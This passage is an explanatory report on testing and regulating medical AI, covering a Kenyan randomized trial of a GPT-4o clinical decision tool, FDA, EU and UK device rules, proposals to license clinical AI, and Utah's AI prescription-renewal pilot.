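The Kenyan trial tested a language model on a much wider range of illnesses. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi between April and July 2025. The patients saw clinical officers, who complete a three-year diploma and often work without a doctor. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to use a tool called AI Consult and 51 to work without it. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o to review the officer's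 notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which the officer could ignore.

An earlier study of AI Consult had raised expectations. In July 2025, OpenAI and Penda reported 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors across nearly 40,000 visits, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*. The randomized trial measured patient outcomes. The main one was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, receiving an inappropriate prescription, or dying.

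Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the AI tool (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but this result was not statistically significant. The estimated effect ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Adjustment mattered because the researchers had randomized officers rather than patients. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while another contributed 90 and 585.

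Diagnosis did seem to improve. Family physicians reviewed 2,000 records and found that the odds of the recorded diagnosis being appropriate were 74 percent higher with the tool. Treatment plans improved by a similar amount. But officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than in patient care. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear improvement in the use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the treatment of high blood pressure.

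Officers also disregarded much of the advice. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed 195 alerts fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all. The physicians thought the officer's choice was justified in only 284 cases. If the physicians were right, a better tool might have made little difference unless officers changed how they used it.

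The trial may also have missed a real benefit. Its designers had planned for treatment failure to fall from 2 percent to 1, a large effect that was unlikely in clinics that already audited their care. The fourteen-day follow-up was also short. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Penda clinical officer who heard an unusual heart sound in an infant and credits AI Consult with helping her catch a heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. She says she would otherwise have sent the child home. A child with an undetected defect might seem well two weeks later, so the trial could have counted the visit as a success. This case shows that the tool can help, but a single case can't establish how often it does.

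Even treatment failure depended partly on expert opinion. Two physicians who did not know which group each patient was in judged every reported event, including whether an officer had missed a diagnosis. Deaths and hospital admissions require much less judgment, but only 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it had either. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in events this rare could take more than 100,000 patients.

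OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance for building the tool, and two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI had no part in the trial's design or analysis, and the main result was less favorable than a company seeking good publicity would have wanted.

### How many patients it takes to rule out rare harm

The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes AI Consult as safe. The reviewers judged that none of the trial's 33 deaths and hospital admissions was due to the tool. This is reassuring about common harms, but a dangerous system could also complete a trial without causing serious harm.

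If a system seriously harms a share *p* of patients, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent patients is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When no harm is seen, the 95 percent upper limit on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent. For small *p*, the chance is close to *e*^(−*np*), which equals 0.05 when *np* is about 3, so the upper limit is about 3/*n*.

| Patients treated without serious harm | Highest plausible rate of harm | Harmed per million patients at that rate |
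|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

For the 4,693 Kenyan patients in the AI group, the limit is about 0.06 percent, or one patient in 1,560. This limit assumes that the reviewers correctly judged the cause of every death and admission, and that the outcomes of patients who saw the same officer were independent. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to establish equal safety for rare events.

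The rule also applies separately to each kind of patient. If only 60 of 3,000 patients have recently had a bleeding ulcer and none of them is harmed, a harm rate of 5 percent is still possible for that group. A system could therefore pass the whole trial and still be dangerous for the woman who needs to restart her blood thinner.

Testing is even harder when the harm also happens without the system. Some patients with an irregular heartbeat will have strokes no matter what anyone recommends, so a trial cannot realistically aim for zero strokes. It needs enough patients to compare two stroke rates and detect a few extra strokes above the usual number.

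### When an update replaces the tested version

Large trials, like the head-to-head studies, can describe a system that its developers have already replaced. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021, and its main result came out in January 2026. The Kenyan trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and its results appeared in Nature Medicine in the summer of 2026. Agweyu and colleagues say readers should treat their findings as a measure of what AI could do at the time rather than a fixed estimate of what it can do.

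An update that improves diagnosis overall might also change the system's advice on restarting blood thinners after a bleed. The earlier trial, in which 3,000 patients were treated safely, would then be weak evidence that the new advice is safe.

When a supplier updates a tested system, a hospital can keep the old version, if the supplier still offers it, and forgo the improvements. Or it can run both versions on stored records. If the versions give different advice for 60 of 3,000 patients, the old test results are still relevant to the other 2,940, and specialists can concentrate on the 60. They can reject an obvious mistake, such as a tenfold dose. But if the new advice is merely unfamiliar, the system may know more than they do, and only new patients' outcomes can show whether the change was an improvement. A supplier that updates its model every three months will have replaced it eight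 times by the time a two-year outcome, such as interval cancer, is known.

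## What can medical regulators control, and what escapes them?

Medical regulators control products that companies sell for a medical purpose. They can demand evidence before such a product goes on sale, limit what it may do, require approval for some later changes and order it off the market. They have much less control over software that only advises doctors, over general chatbots that people consult about their health, and over the foundation models inside medical products.

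Whether device law covers a product depends on its intended use, the purpose its manufacturer declares. The FDA reviews a diabetes-management product that uses a language model to explain how to adjust insulin, but not a general chatbot that uses the same model to give the same explanation. Language models are a form of generative AI (GenAI), which produces new text, images or other content. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a post by a consulting firm that helps companies get devices cleared, quotes the agency's principle that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices."

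### How device law works

The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk). Most Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, go on sale without FDA review. The maker of a Class II device usually has to show that it is about as safe and effective as a similar device already on the market, a process called 510(k) clearance. If nothing similar exists and the risk is low or moderate, the maker can take the De Novo route, which creates a category that later products can cite. A Class III device, such as an artificial heart valve, needs full approval, usually with clinical trials.

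A manufacturer must return to the FDA before making a change to a device that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The exception is a change covered by a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes planned changes in advance and the tests each must pass. The FDA accepted the first of these plans in 2020, several years before Congress authorized them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

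Companies carry out most recalls voluntarily, but the FDA can order one if a device is likely to cause serious injury or death. Either way, someone first has to connect the harm to the device. If a patient bleeds after restarting a blood thinner on a system's advice, her doctors may see only a known side effect of the drug, so nobody would report the software.

### What the FDA has allowed so far

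In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the result is either a referral to an eye specialist or a recommendation to test again in 12 months. In a study of 900 patients at 10 primary care sites, the software correctly identified 87.4 percent of those with more than mild disease and 89.5 percent of those without it, according to the FDA's announcement.

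IDx-DR missed about one affected patient in eight. The FDA could accept this because the task was narrow and the errors were measurable. Specialist graders set the reference standard using more detailed images than the software received, so the standard did not depend on the clinic's own doctors. A false alarm usually leads to one specialist visit. A missed case is more serious, but many of those patients would get another chance at the next screening. IDx-DR is authorized to act alone although it is not better than the best eye doctors.

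UpDoc, whose software follows up with patients between visits, received clearance for an insulin-dosing product on 23 December 2025. Innolitics describes it as a narrow language-model function that a clinician supervises, with "a deterministic protocol on the inside", meaning that the patient can talk freely but fixed rules determine the treatment. For example, a rule might raise the dose by two units after three mornings of high blood sugar. A clinician can approve that rule in advance, even if she could never follow the model's reasoning.

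Having a rule set the dose is a practical way to limit a system that might otherwise outreason its supervisor, but it gives up any benefit from letting the model choose a better dose. The rule's safety also depends on the accuracy of the numbers collected in the conversation. If the model records a blood sugar of 115 as 150, even a sound rule could raise the dose when it shouldn't.

Officials do not seem to count UpDoc as generative AI. In September 2026, MedTech Dive quoted a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, as saying that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none with a generative one. An earlier FDA summary may explain UpDoc's exclusion, because it counts a device as generative only if a generative model is "integral to the device's output or functionality". If fixed rules produce the dose, the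 department may not consider UpDoc's model integral, though that is a generous reading because patients deal mainly with the model.

More ambitious products are on the way. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes two tools that draft reports on chest X-rays for a radiologist to review. In 2026, both received the FDA's breakthrough designation, which speeds up development and review but does not permit sale. A separate FDA pilot, TEMPO, exempts participants from premarket authorization while they collect data from real use. MedTech Dive reports that one participant is Limbic, which provides cognitive behavioral therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

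### When a clinician "can review the basis"

In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from device regulation. The exempt software must work from ordinary medical information rather than analyze images or signals such as heart tracings. It must also support a health professional's decision and let her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software. The FDA updated its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the agency considers whether the software supports or replaces a professional's judgment and whether she can review the basis for its recommendations.

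The exemption makes sense for a program that applies a published guideline. If the program recommends a lower dose because the patient has poor kidney function, the doctor can check the recommendation against the guideline, so the FDA doesn't need to review the program.

The phrase "can review" becomes ambiguous once the system reasons better than the physician. It could mean that she can see the patient's data, the sources and the stated reasons, that she can follow the argument, or that she would notice if the argument were wrong. For a simple guideline, a physician who can do one of these can usually do all three. In the blood thinner case, she could see every fact the system used and follow every sentence of its explanation, yet be unable to tell whether it had correctly weighed the risk of a stroke against the risk of a bleed. She can review the basis for the recommendation in the first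 two senses but not in the third, which is the only one that protects the patient.

A system like this could plausibly qualify for the exemption because it advises a physician, works from the written record and can show its reasons. A much less capable program that measures a nodule on a scan could not, because it analyzes an image. Eligibility therefore depends more on the kind of data a program uses than on how hard its advice is to check.

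The phrase could have a testable meaning. Suppose a company shows physicians 100 recommendations, 20 of them wrong. If the physicians reject 15 of the 20 wrong ones and only 4 of the 80 right ones, they can review the basis. If they reject 5 of the 20 and 20 of the 80, they have rejected a quarter of each, so the explanations have not helped them tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Such a test needs cases with known answers, so it would be of little use for decisions like the one about the blood thinner. A company that considers its software exempt also has no duty to run the test or show the FDA the result.

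The January guidance also relaxed an earlier restriction. The FDA said it did not intend to enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software only because it gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate. But someone has to decide whether only one option is appropriate, and a stronger system and its physicians may disagree about that.

### Chatbots and borrowed models

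The exemption for decision support covers only software for professionals. General chatbots escape regulation because their makers don't sell them as medical devices. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive she considers them one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. The same article cites a study in which nearly a quarter of language-model users said they had used one for mental health.

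Limiting medical regulation to products intended for medical use is sensible in most cases, since a kitchen knife doesn't become a surgical instrument when someone removes a splinter with it. This reasoning is weaker for a chatbot that gives personal medical advice to millions of people in reply to ordinary questions, because its maker knows about this use and trains the model to handle it. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions whether or not companies market them for health.

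The gap also affects what companies build. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools now on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by handling paperwork or following established guidelines. Stricter rules for medical products could push more companies to avoid regulation and leave patients with chatbots that no regulator has checked. Looser rules would narrow the gap, but they would do so by weakening the protections that regulated products give patients.

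Foundation models create the third gap. When a company builds a device on another company's model, the FDA holds the device maker responsible for the finished product. The agency can order the device maker to stop selling, but device law gives it little authority over a supplier that sells only a general model. The device maker may also be unable to explain the model. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the manufacturer may lack access to the model's training, architecture, test methods and updates.

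Contracts can close part of this gap. A hospital software company can insist on a fixed version of the model, advance notice of updates and a right to audit. A small company may lack the bargaining power to get these terms from a supplier with hundreds of millions of other users.

### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions about how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. On the page introducing it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency says the paper does not change its policy or take a position on whether its existing legal powers would cover the ideas discussed.

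The paper first classifies risk on two axes. One is how independently the software acts, which ranges from giving information, such as a heart-risk score, to directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics gives these examples from the paper.

| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
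|---|---|---|
| Informs or directs a person | Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advising whether chest pain needs emergency care, or how to adjust insulin |
| Acts alone | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting a set of orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke |

The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance. Hall Render reports that adding "talk to your doctor" might not make advice any less directive, and that a conversation can move from general information to instructions. The agency also asks whether to treat a tool as riskier when its users are patients or generalists rather than specialists, because they may be less able to judge its output. For tools that decide who needs urgent care, it counts both sending too many people to hospital and sending too few as harms.

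Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the grid to an existing device safety standard that considers the probability and severity of harm. As software becomes more independent, Lenz writes, oversight decreases and wrong outputs become more likely to cause harm. That is true if the supervisor can catch errors. If she can't, a supervised system differs less from one that acts alone than the grid suggests. A system whose recommendations a physician approves 99 times in 100 may be classed as supervised but be nearly autonomous in practice. The FDA's question about generalists comes close to this problem, but it would also apply to specialists if the system were better than they are.

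Covington points out that the paper doesn't say which software counts as a device, how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing classes. Companies therefore can't yet tell from the paper what they would have to prove.

### Benchmarks first, then patients

The usual way to test software is to try a representative sample of inputs and check the outputs. The FDA doubts this is practical for a device that accepts free text. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a patient allow more than a billion combinations, and free text allows many more.

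The agency is therefore considering an approach loosely modeled on how doctors qualify, since doctors are not tested on every patient they might meet. The first stage would be benchmarking, or large-scale testing without patients. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the condition that companies test "the final user-facing device" as they intend to deploy it, so a good score for the foundation model alone would not be enough.

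Innolitics lists ten elements that the benchmarks might cover. Several of them bear directly on oversight:

- whether the device recognizes an emergency and escalates in time;
- whether it admits uncertainty and defers to a clinician when it should;
- whether it stays within its permitted task when a user tries to push it further;
- whether it gives consistent answers when someone rephrases a question or repeats it;
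- whether an agent stops for human approval before an irreversible action.

The second stage, clinical confirmation, would test the device under realistic conditions. The options range from running it on past patients' data to a prospective study, which might be a randomized trial. Between these are shadow deployment, conversations with actors, and clinicians judging real cases. The FDA says not every device would need a prospective study. This is reasonable for a device that suggests a cream for poison ivy, but the blood thinner system would need a randomized trial.

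Choosing what to compare the device with is harder. Innolitics reports that for outputs with no single right answer, the FDA suggests either the consensus of a panel of clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". Grading by a panel has the same drawbacks as any answer key written by experts. Comparing the device with a median clinician avoids those drawbacks if patients' outcomes decide who was right, but the standard is low. A device could pass by being slightly better than an average doctor. That would justify selling it, but it wouldn't help a doctor decide what to do when she disagrees with the device.

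Companies normally derive a device's pass marks from a specification of what it should do. Lenz's more basic objection is that the paper doesn't explain how to write one for a device whose outputs vary and whose behavior keeps changing. She also suspects that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are mostly new names for what device makers already call verification and validation.

### Changes after approval

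A generative device can change when its maker rewrites the model's instructions, when it searches a different set of documents, or when the supplier replaces the model. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is considering a range of controls for such changes. A company might only have to record some changes in its own quality system, but might need the FDA's authorization before making others.

The proposed method is to rerun the original benchmarks and compare results. A company could do this every night to catch a supplier that has changed its model without notice, as Innolitics has suggested since 2024. This would be inexpensive and would detect large changes quickly, but it could miss a change that affects only a small group of patients. Suppose a benchmark of 1,000 cases includes five people who recently bled from an ulcer, and an update makes the device wrong about all five. The overall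 score would fall by at most half a percentage point, and a slight improvement in treating sore throats could hide the loss. Only a case-by-case comparison of the two versions would reveal these errors.

Hall Render observes that predetermined change plans fit this situation badly, because a company has to describe a change in advance and often can't predict what its supplier will do. A plan could instead specify the tests that any new model must pass. That would let improvements reach patients sooner, but the FDA would be approving future products based on those tests, so it would have to be very confident in them.

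The paper also discusses letting model developers voluntarily file confidential descriptions of their models with the FDA, and accepting less certainty before sale in return for relying more on monitoring afterward.

### Agents

The FDA asks separately about AI agents. According to Hall Render, an agent that schedules appointments or writes up notes may not be a medical device, while one that controls another medical device or takes clinically significant action probably is. A single agent may do both. For example, postponing an appointment is an administrative action, but it becomes a dangerous clinical decision if the patient's last message mentioned black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding.

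Pass marks are also harder to set for long tasks. In PhysicianBench, models were often broadly right but left the task incomplete, so testing an agent's steps separately could make it look safer than it is. The FDA has asked how an agent's independence, use of outside tools and chains of related actions should affect what counts as acceptable, but it has not proposed separate rules for agents.

### What the comments want

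The FDA received more than 500 comments with competing views by its October deadline, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. The commenters included patients, healthcare providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

People disagree about who should evaluate medical AI. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices. The groups argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Their argument fits the evidence that a doctor can't find a program's systematic faults from her own patients, but it also serves the providers' interests, and a developer can't see everything that happens in a hospital.

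Business groups are more concerned with scope. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports the two axes but asks the FDA to leave out software outside the legal definition of a device. It warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access and discourage investment. Patient advocates such as Abinader want that software included, since the products that worry them most fall outside the definition. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, had already told the FDA in response to an earlier request that new monitoring rules could duplicate existing ones, according to MedTech Dive.

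Companies disagree about how much they need new rules. The chief executive of Aidoc, which is developing one of the chest X-ray tools, told MedTech Dive that specific guidance would be helpful but not critical. UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, thinks companies will face a patchwork of regulations unless the FDA leads. UpDoc already has its clearance, so it would benefit from clear federal rules that later competitors must also meet.

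### Does the agency have the power?

Lawyers disagree about how much of this the FDA could do under existing law. Lenz thinks the proposals for testing before sale fit existing processes, but that those for control after sale may need new powers. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* says the approach "would almost certainly require statutory changes". The FDA can issue guidance by itself but would need Congress to change the law.

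Lenz's narrower view seems more likely to be right about benchmarks, because the FDA already decides what evidence to accept for a device. It is harder to see how the FDA could force a foundation model supplier to disclose anything, which is presumably why the proposed files are voluntary.

Even guidance may take years. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance documents followed years later, according to Covington. In the meantime, the agency made policy through individual decisions, as with the first change control plans. Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's digital health center, has said the goal this time is "formal policy guidance", according to Mondaq's report on the X-ray tools.

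### The European Union

European device law is stricter about advice. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally at least Class IIa, the lower of two middle classes. If a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm, the software belongs in Class III. The regulation has no exemption for software that lets a clinician review the basis for its advice. The blood thinner system, which might fall outside FDA regulation entirely, would therefore probably face the most demanding review in Europe. Private organizations called notified bodies, designated by national governments, carry out these reviews.

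The EU's AI Act adds human oversight duties for high-risk systems, including any AI medical device that a notified body must assess under device law. Article 14 requires the manufacturer to design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

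These articles describe much of what a supervisor needs and divide responsibility sensibly between the manufacturer and the hospital. But they don't cover how to find a competent overseer for a system that is better than every available doctor. A hospital could formally satisfy Article 26 by appointing a well-trained cardiologist with full authority to override the system, even if each of her overrides made care worse.

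The duties are also not yet in force for medical devices. An amending law known as the Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, The National Law Review reported that month. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising device law to take medical devices out of the direct reach of the AI Act's high-risk rules and put some software in lower risk classes. If that proposal becomes law unchanged, Articles 14 and 26 will not apply directly to medical devices, and the Commission will have to write similar requirements into device law.

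Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required most developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on their models information about the models' capabilities and limitations. A European device maker therefore has a legal right to some information that an American one has to negotiate for. That information doesn't include evidence that the model is safe for patients, and the developer can still replace the model.

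### The United Kingdom

Britain's device rules date from 2002 and put much medical software in the lowest class, where the manufacturer certifies its own product. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has been planning to change this while it learns more about AI through a scheme called the AI Airlock.

The Airlock is a regulatory sandbox in which companies work with the MHRA and the National Health Service to find out what evidence a difficult product would need. The first round, which began in 2024, included a language model that answers clinicians' questions from national guidelines. A second round of seven products, including software that writes clinical notes, followed in 2025. Taking part does not give a company permission to sell its product. The scheme lets officials see how real products fail before they write rules, but about a dozen products are too few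 to show how often such failures happen.

In September 2025 the MHRA also set up the National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, chaired by the ophthalmologist Alastair Denniston, to recommend a new framework. Its call for evidence covered how to modernize the rules, how to keep patients safe as AI systems change, and how to divide responsibility among regulators, companies, health services and individual clinicians. The commission can only advise. Its recommendations, including any to end self-certification for high-risk software, will take effect only if the MHRA and ministers turn them into law.

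### Whether regulators can keep up

All three systems depend on an agency with enough people to read the evidence. In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA but spare device reviewers. Even a fully staffed agency would struggle to approve every update. If companies changed the underlying model in each of 300 generative devices four times a year, the FDA would face 1,200 reviews a year in addition to those for new products. It will probably have to let companies test most changes themselves, and reserve its own reviewers for the riskiest.

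The FDA is considering whether independent organizations could run benchmarks, maintain test data or supply expert judges, according to Arnold & Porter. That would add capacity and let reviewers compare products on a common test. But if these organizations depended on fees from device makers, they would have a reason to be lenient.

Regulators also depend on developers for most of what they know. The FDA usually reviews studies that companies designed and paid for, and rarely runs its own. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, expects the agency to be "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates" about generative devices. A company can leave an unfavorable finding out of a report, or never run the study that would have produced it.

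A regulator has an advantage over the physician at the bedside because it doesn't have to decide today whether the woman with the ulcer should restart her blood thinner. It can refuse to approve the system until a trial has compared strokes, bleeds and deaths among patients like her, and its staff can read those results without being better at cardiology than the system. This power applies only to products that need approval.

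## Should a medical AI be licensed like a doctor?

Device approval suits a product with a narrow purpose, such as finding diabetic eye damage in a photograph. A system that questions patients, diagnoses them and chooses their treatment is doing a doctor's work, and governments license doctors to practise after examinations and supervised training, rather than approving them one task at a time. Some researchers want to license medical AI the same way, and Utah already lets companies prescribe with AI under conditions that resemble a trainee doctor's.

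### The proposals

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2025 that regulators should treat generative AI in health care like a clinician, requiring a licence and supervision. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel developed the idea in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, which JAMA published in April 2026. Wachter and Emanuel disagree about whether doctors should keep the final say, but a licence can suit either view because it can be narrow or broad.

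In an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Bergman describes how a model would get a licence to provide primary care at a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians. The model must first score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three steps of the United States Medical Licensing Examination and any relevant specialty exams. It then works under supervision in the clinic, like a new doctor in residency, while human clinicians review its cases. If it performs adequately on a set number of patients, it receives a licence for defined tasks in that clinic. For example, it might be allowed to take histories and recommend next steps but need a clinician to prescribe. The licence lasts one or two years, with monitoring throughout.

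Patients who now wait weeks or drive for hours to see a doctor could consult the system online. It might settle a routine problem immediately and would refer anything serious or outside its scope to a person. Bergman thinks that making existing doctors more productive with AI can't close a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians, and that only systems working with little or no supervision would add enough capacity.

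Yet the licence in his example would not let the system treat the woman with the ulcer by itself. It could recommend restarting her blood thinner, but a clinician would have to decide whether to prescribe it, and would find the recommendation as hard to judge as her physician did. A broader licence would help a clinic without doctors more, but it would remove the clinician's check.

Bergman and his co-authors want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the Department of Health and Human Services. The office, funded by developers' fees, would certify autonomous systems. Medical specialty boards and the organizations that accredit hospitals and doctors' training would help set its standards. States would have to accept its certificates but could still regulate scope of practice and supervision. A recent White House order proposes that the federal government review some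 of the most powerful AI models before release. Bergman doubts that prerelease review could do the office's job, because the risk to patients depends on where and how a clinic uses the model.

### Where the comparison with doctors breaks down

A medical licensing exam tests a small part of what a doctor needs to know. It works because a person who has learned enough medicine to pass usually has other, untested abilities, such as noticing that a chart belongs to a different patient. Passing is weaker evidence of such abilities in a language model. When Wu and colleagues changed irrelevant details in their cases, every model performed worse. In PhysicianBench, models sometimes wrote the right action in a note but never placed the order. The exam would be unlikely to reveal either fault. The best current models would probably also score as well as the median candidate, so the exam would exclude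 few of them.

The proposal combines the exam with supervised work, which could reveal missing orders and misread records. Bergman also insists that clinics test a system on their own patients. He cites the Epic Sepsis Model as a warning against trusting a vendor's results.

But a senior doctor can correct a resident because she knows more. If the trainee is a system that outperforms her, she may mark some of its best decisions as mistakes. Testing a system by its agreement with experts has the same flaw. Supervision could still catch a tenfold overdose, but it would be a poor way to decide whether the system is ready to handle cases like the woman's.

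A model's mistake can also reach more patients than a doctor's. A doctor with a mistaken belief about when to restart blood thinners might treat five such patients a year. If 400 clinics used a model with the same belief, it would affect 2,000. The 400 doctors it replaced would have made different mistakes, so a second opinion could have caught some of them. But a repeated error is easier to find if someone pools the records. Two extra bleeds at one clinic look like bad luck, while a pattern across 2,000 patients could show up within a year. Bergman's licence covers one setting, and he asks each health system to measure outcomes in its own patients. That would reveal local failures, but the federal office would have to combine the results to find a rare error shared by all the clinics.

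A model can also change overnight and, unlike a doctor, might suddenly lose medical knowledge it had when it was licensed. A supplier might replace its model several times during a two-year licence. The proposal's ongoing monitoring might detect a decline, but only after the new version had begun treating patients. The office could instead license each version separately. A new version could retake the exam in an afternoon, but a new period of supervised work might take months, and patients would have to wait for any improvement.

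A doctor who loses her licence loses her income and a profession she spent a decade entering, which gives her a strong reason to be careful. A model has no income or career to lose, so proponents would place responsibility on people and organizations. Bergman says the institution that uses the system would carry much of it. A company whose only product lost its licence everywhere could lose more than any doctor. But it might also accept occasional harm as a normal part of business, and those who decided to release the product may have left by the time anyone notices the harm.

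### The nurse practitioner model

Morrell, Shachar and Weiss (2022), in *The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence*, prefer to compare autonomous AI to nurse practitioners. Some American states let nurse practitioners practise independently, some require them to collaborate with a physician, and some require a physician to supervise them. Morrell and colleagues would have the FDA assign each autonomous product to one of these three arrangements, with independence only for the lowest-risk products.

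For the other products, physicians at the practice would sign a written protocol listing which functions were switched on and how they would check them. A clinic could, for example, let a system take histories but not renew prescriptions for blood thinners. The physicians would have to specialize in the relevant field and be trained on the product. A regulator could revoke the protocol after complaints and, if necessary, bar a physician from signing another.

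This plan responds to a weakness in device law. Morrell and colleagues cite an FDA estimate that only 0.5 percent of incidents involving medical devices are ever reported. They also cite a review which found that independent nurse practitioners improve access to care without lowering its quality, but this is weak evidence about software. The plan also assumes that a qualified physician is available and can judge the product's work. That may be false in a rural clinic, and it would be doubtful anywhere if the product were better than its supervisor.

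### Doctronic in Utah

In January 2026, Utah became the first state to let an AI system renew prescriptions. The system belongs to Doctronic, a company that offers a free medical chatbot and $39 video visits with doctors. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) set a 12-month term that the state could extend. Despite its title, all the parties had signed it by late October 2025.

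Under the contract, the state's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice, or against the company's doctors for putting their names on renewals for patients they never dealt with. The contract doesn't license the system as a doctor. The waiver covers only these state enforcement actions, so federal law still applies and patients can still sue.

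A patient verifies her identity and uploads a photograph of her pill bottle or its label. The system checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription. It then asks what the drug is for and how well it is working, and checks for side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent medical events. If all seems well, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. If not, it refers her to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

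The approved drugs include apixaban and rivaroxaban, two blood thinners for irregular heartbeat. Suppose the woman with the ulcer still had a prescription for one of them from before her bleed and asked Doctronic to renew it. The system should refer her to a doctor if she mentioned the bleed. But she might not mention it if she thought it was a stomach problem unrelated to her heart medicine, and her bottle and pharmacy record could both look normal.

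Oversight loosens in three phases. A physician approves every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the system sends the renewals itself and a physician reviews each one afterward. After that, physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. Doctronic must report how often physicians agree with the system, but the contract sets no level of agreement for moving to the next phase. The later phases add benchmarks for patient satisfaction, speed, and how often patients or pharmacists ask for a doctor. None of the benchmarks measures strokes or bleeds, though the company must report any harm it learns of.

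The state has since changed one of these rules so that each group of medicines needs 250 renewals of its own before it can advance, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office must still approve the move. This is an improvement, because under the old rule 250 renewals of allergy tablets and cholesterol pills could have led to unsupervised renewals of blood thinners.

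### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board, made up of doctors and physician assistants who advise the state on medical licences, learned about the pilot only after it had begun. On 20 April 2026, it called for the pilot's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The board wrote that every prescription renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and make sure the medicine still works. Without this, patients could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* reports that the board's chair, Alan Smith, had told a meeting in March that he feared nothing would happen "until we have some deaths".

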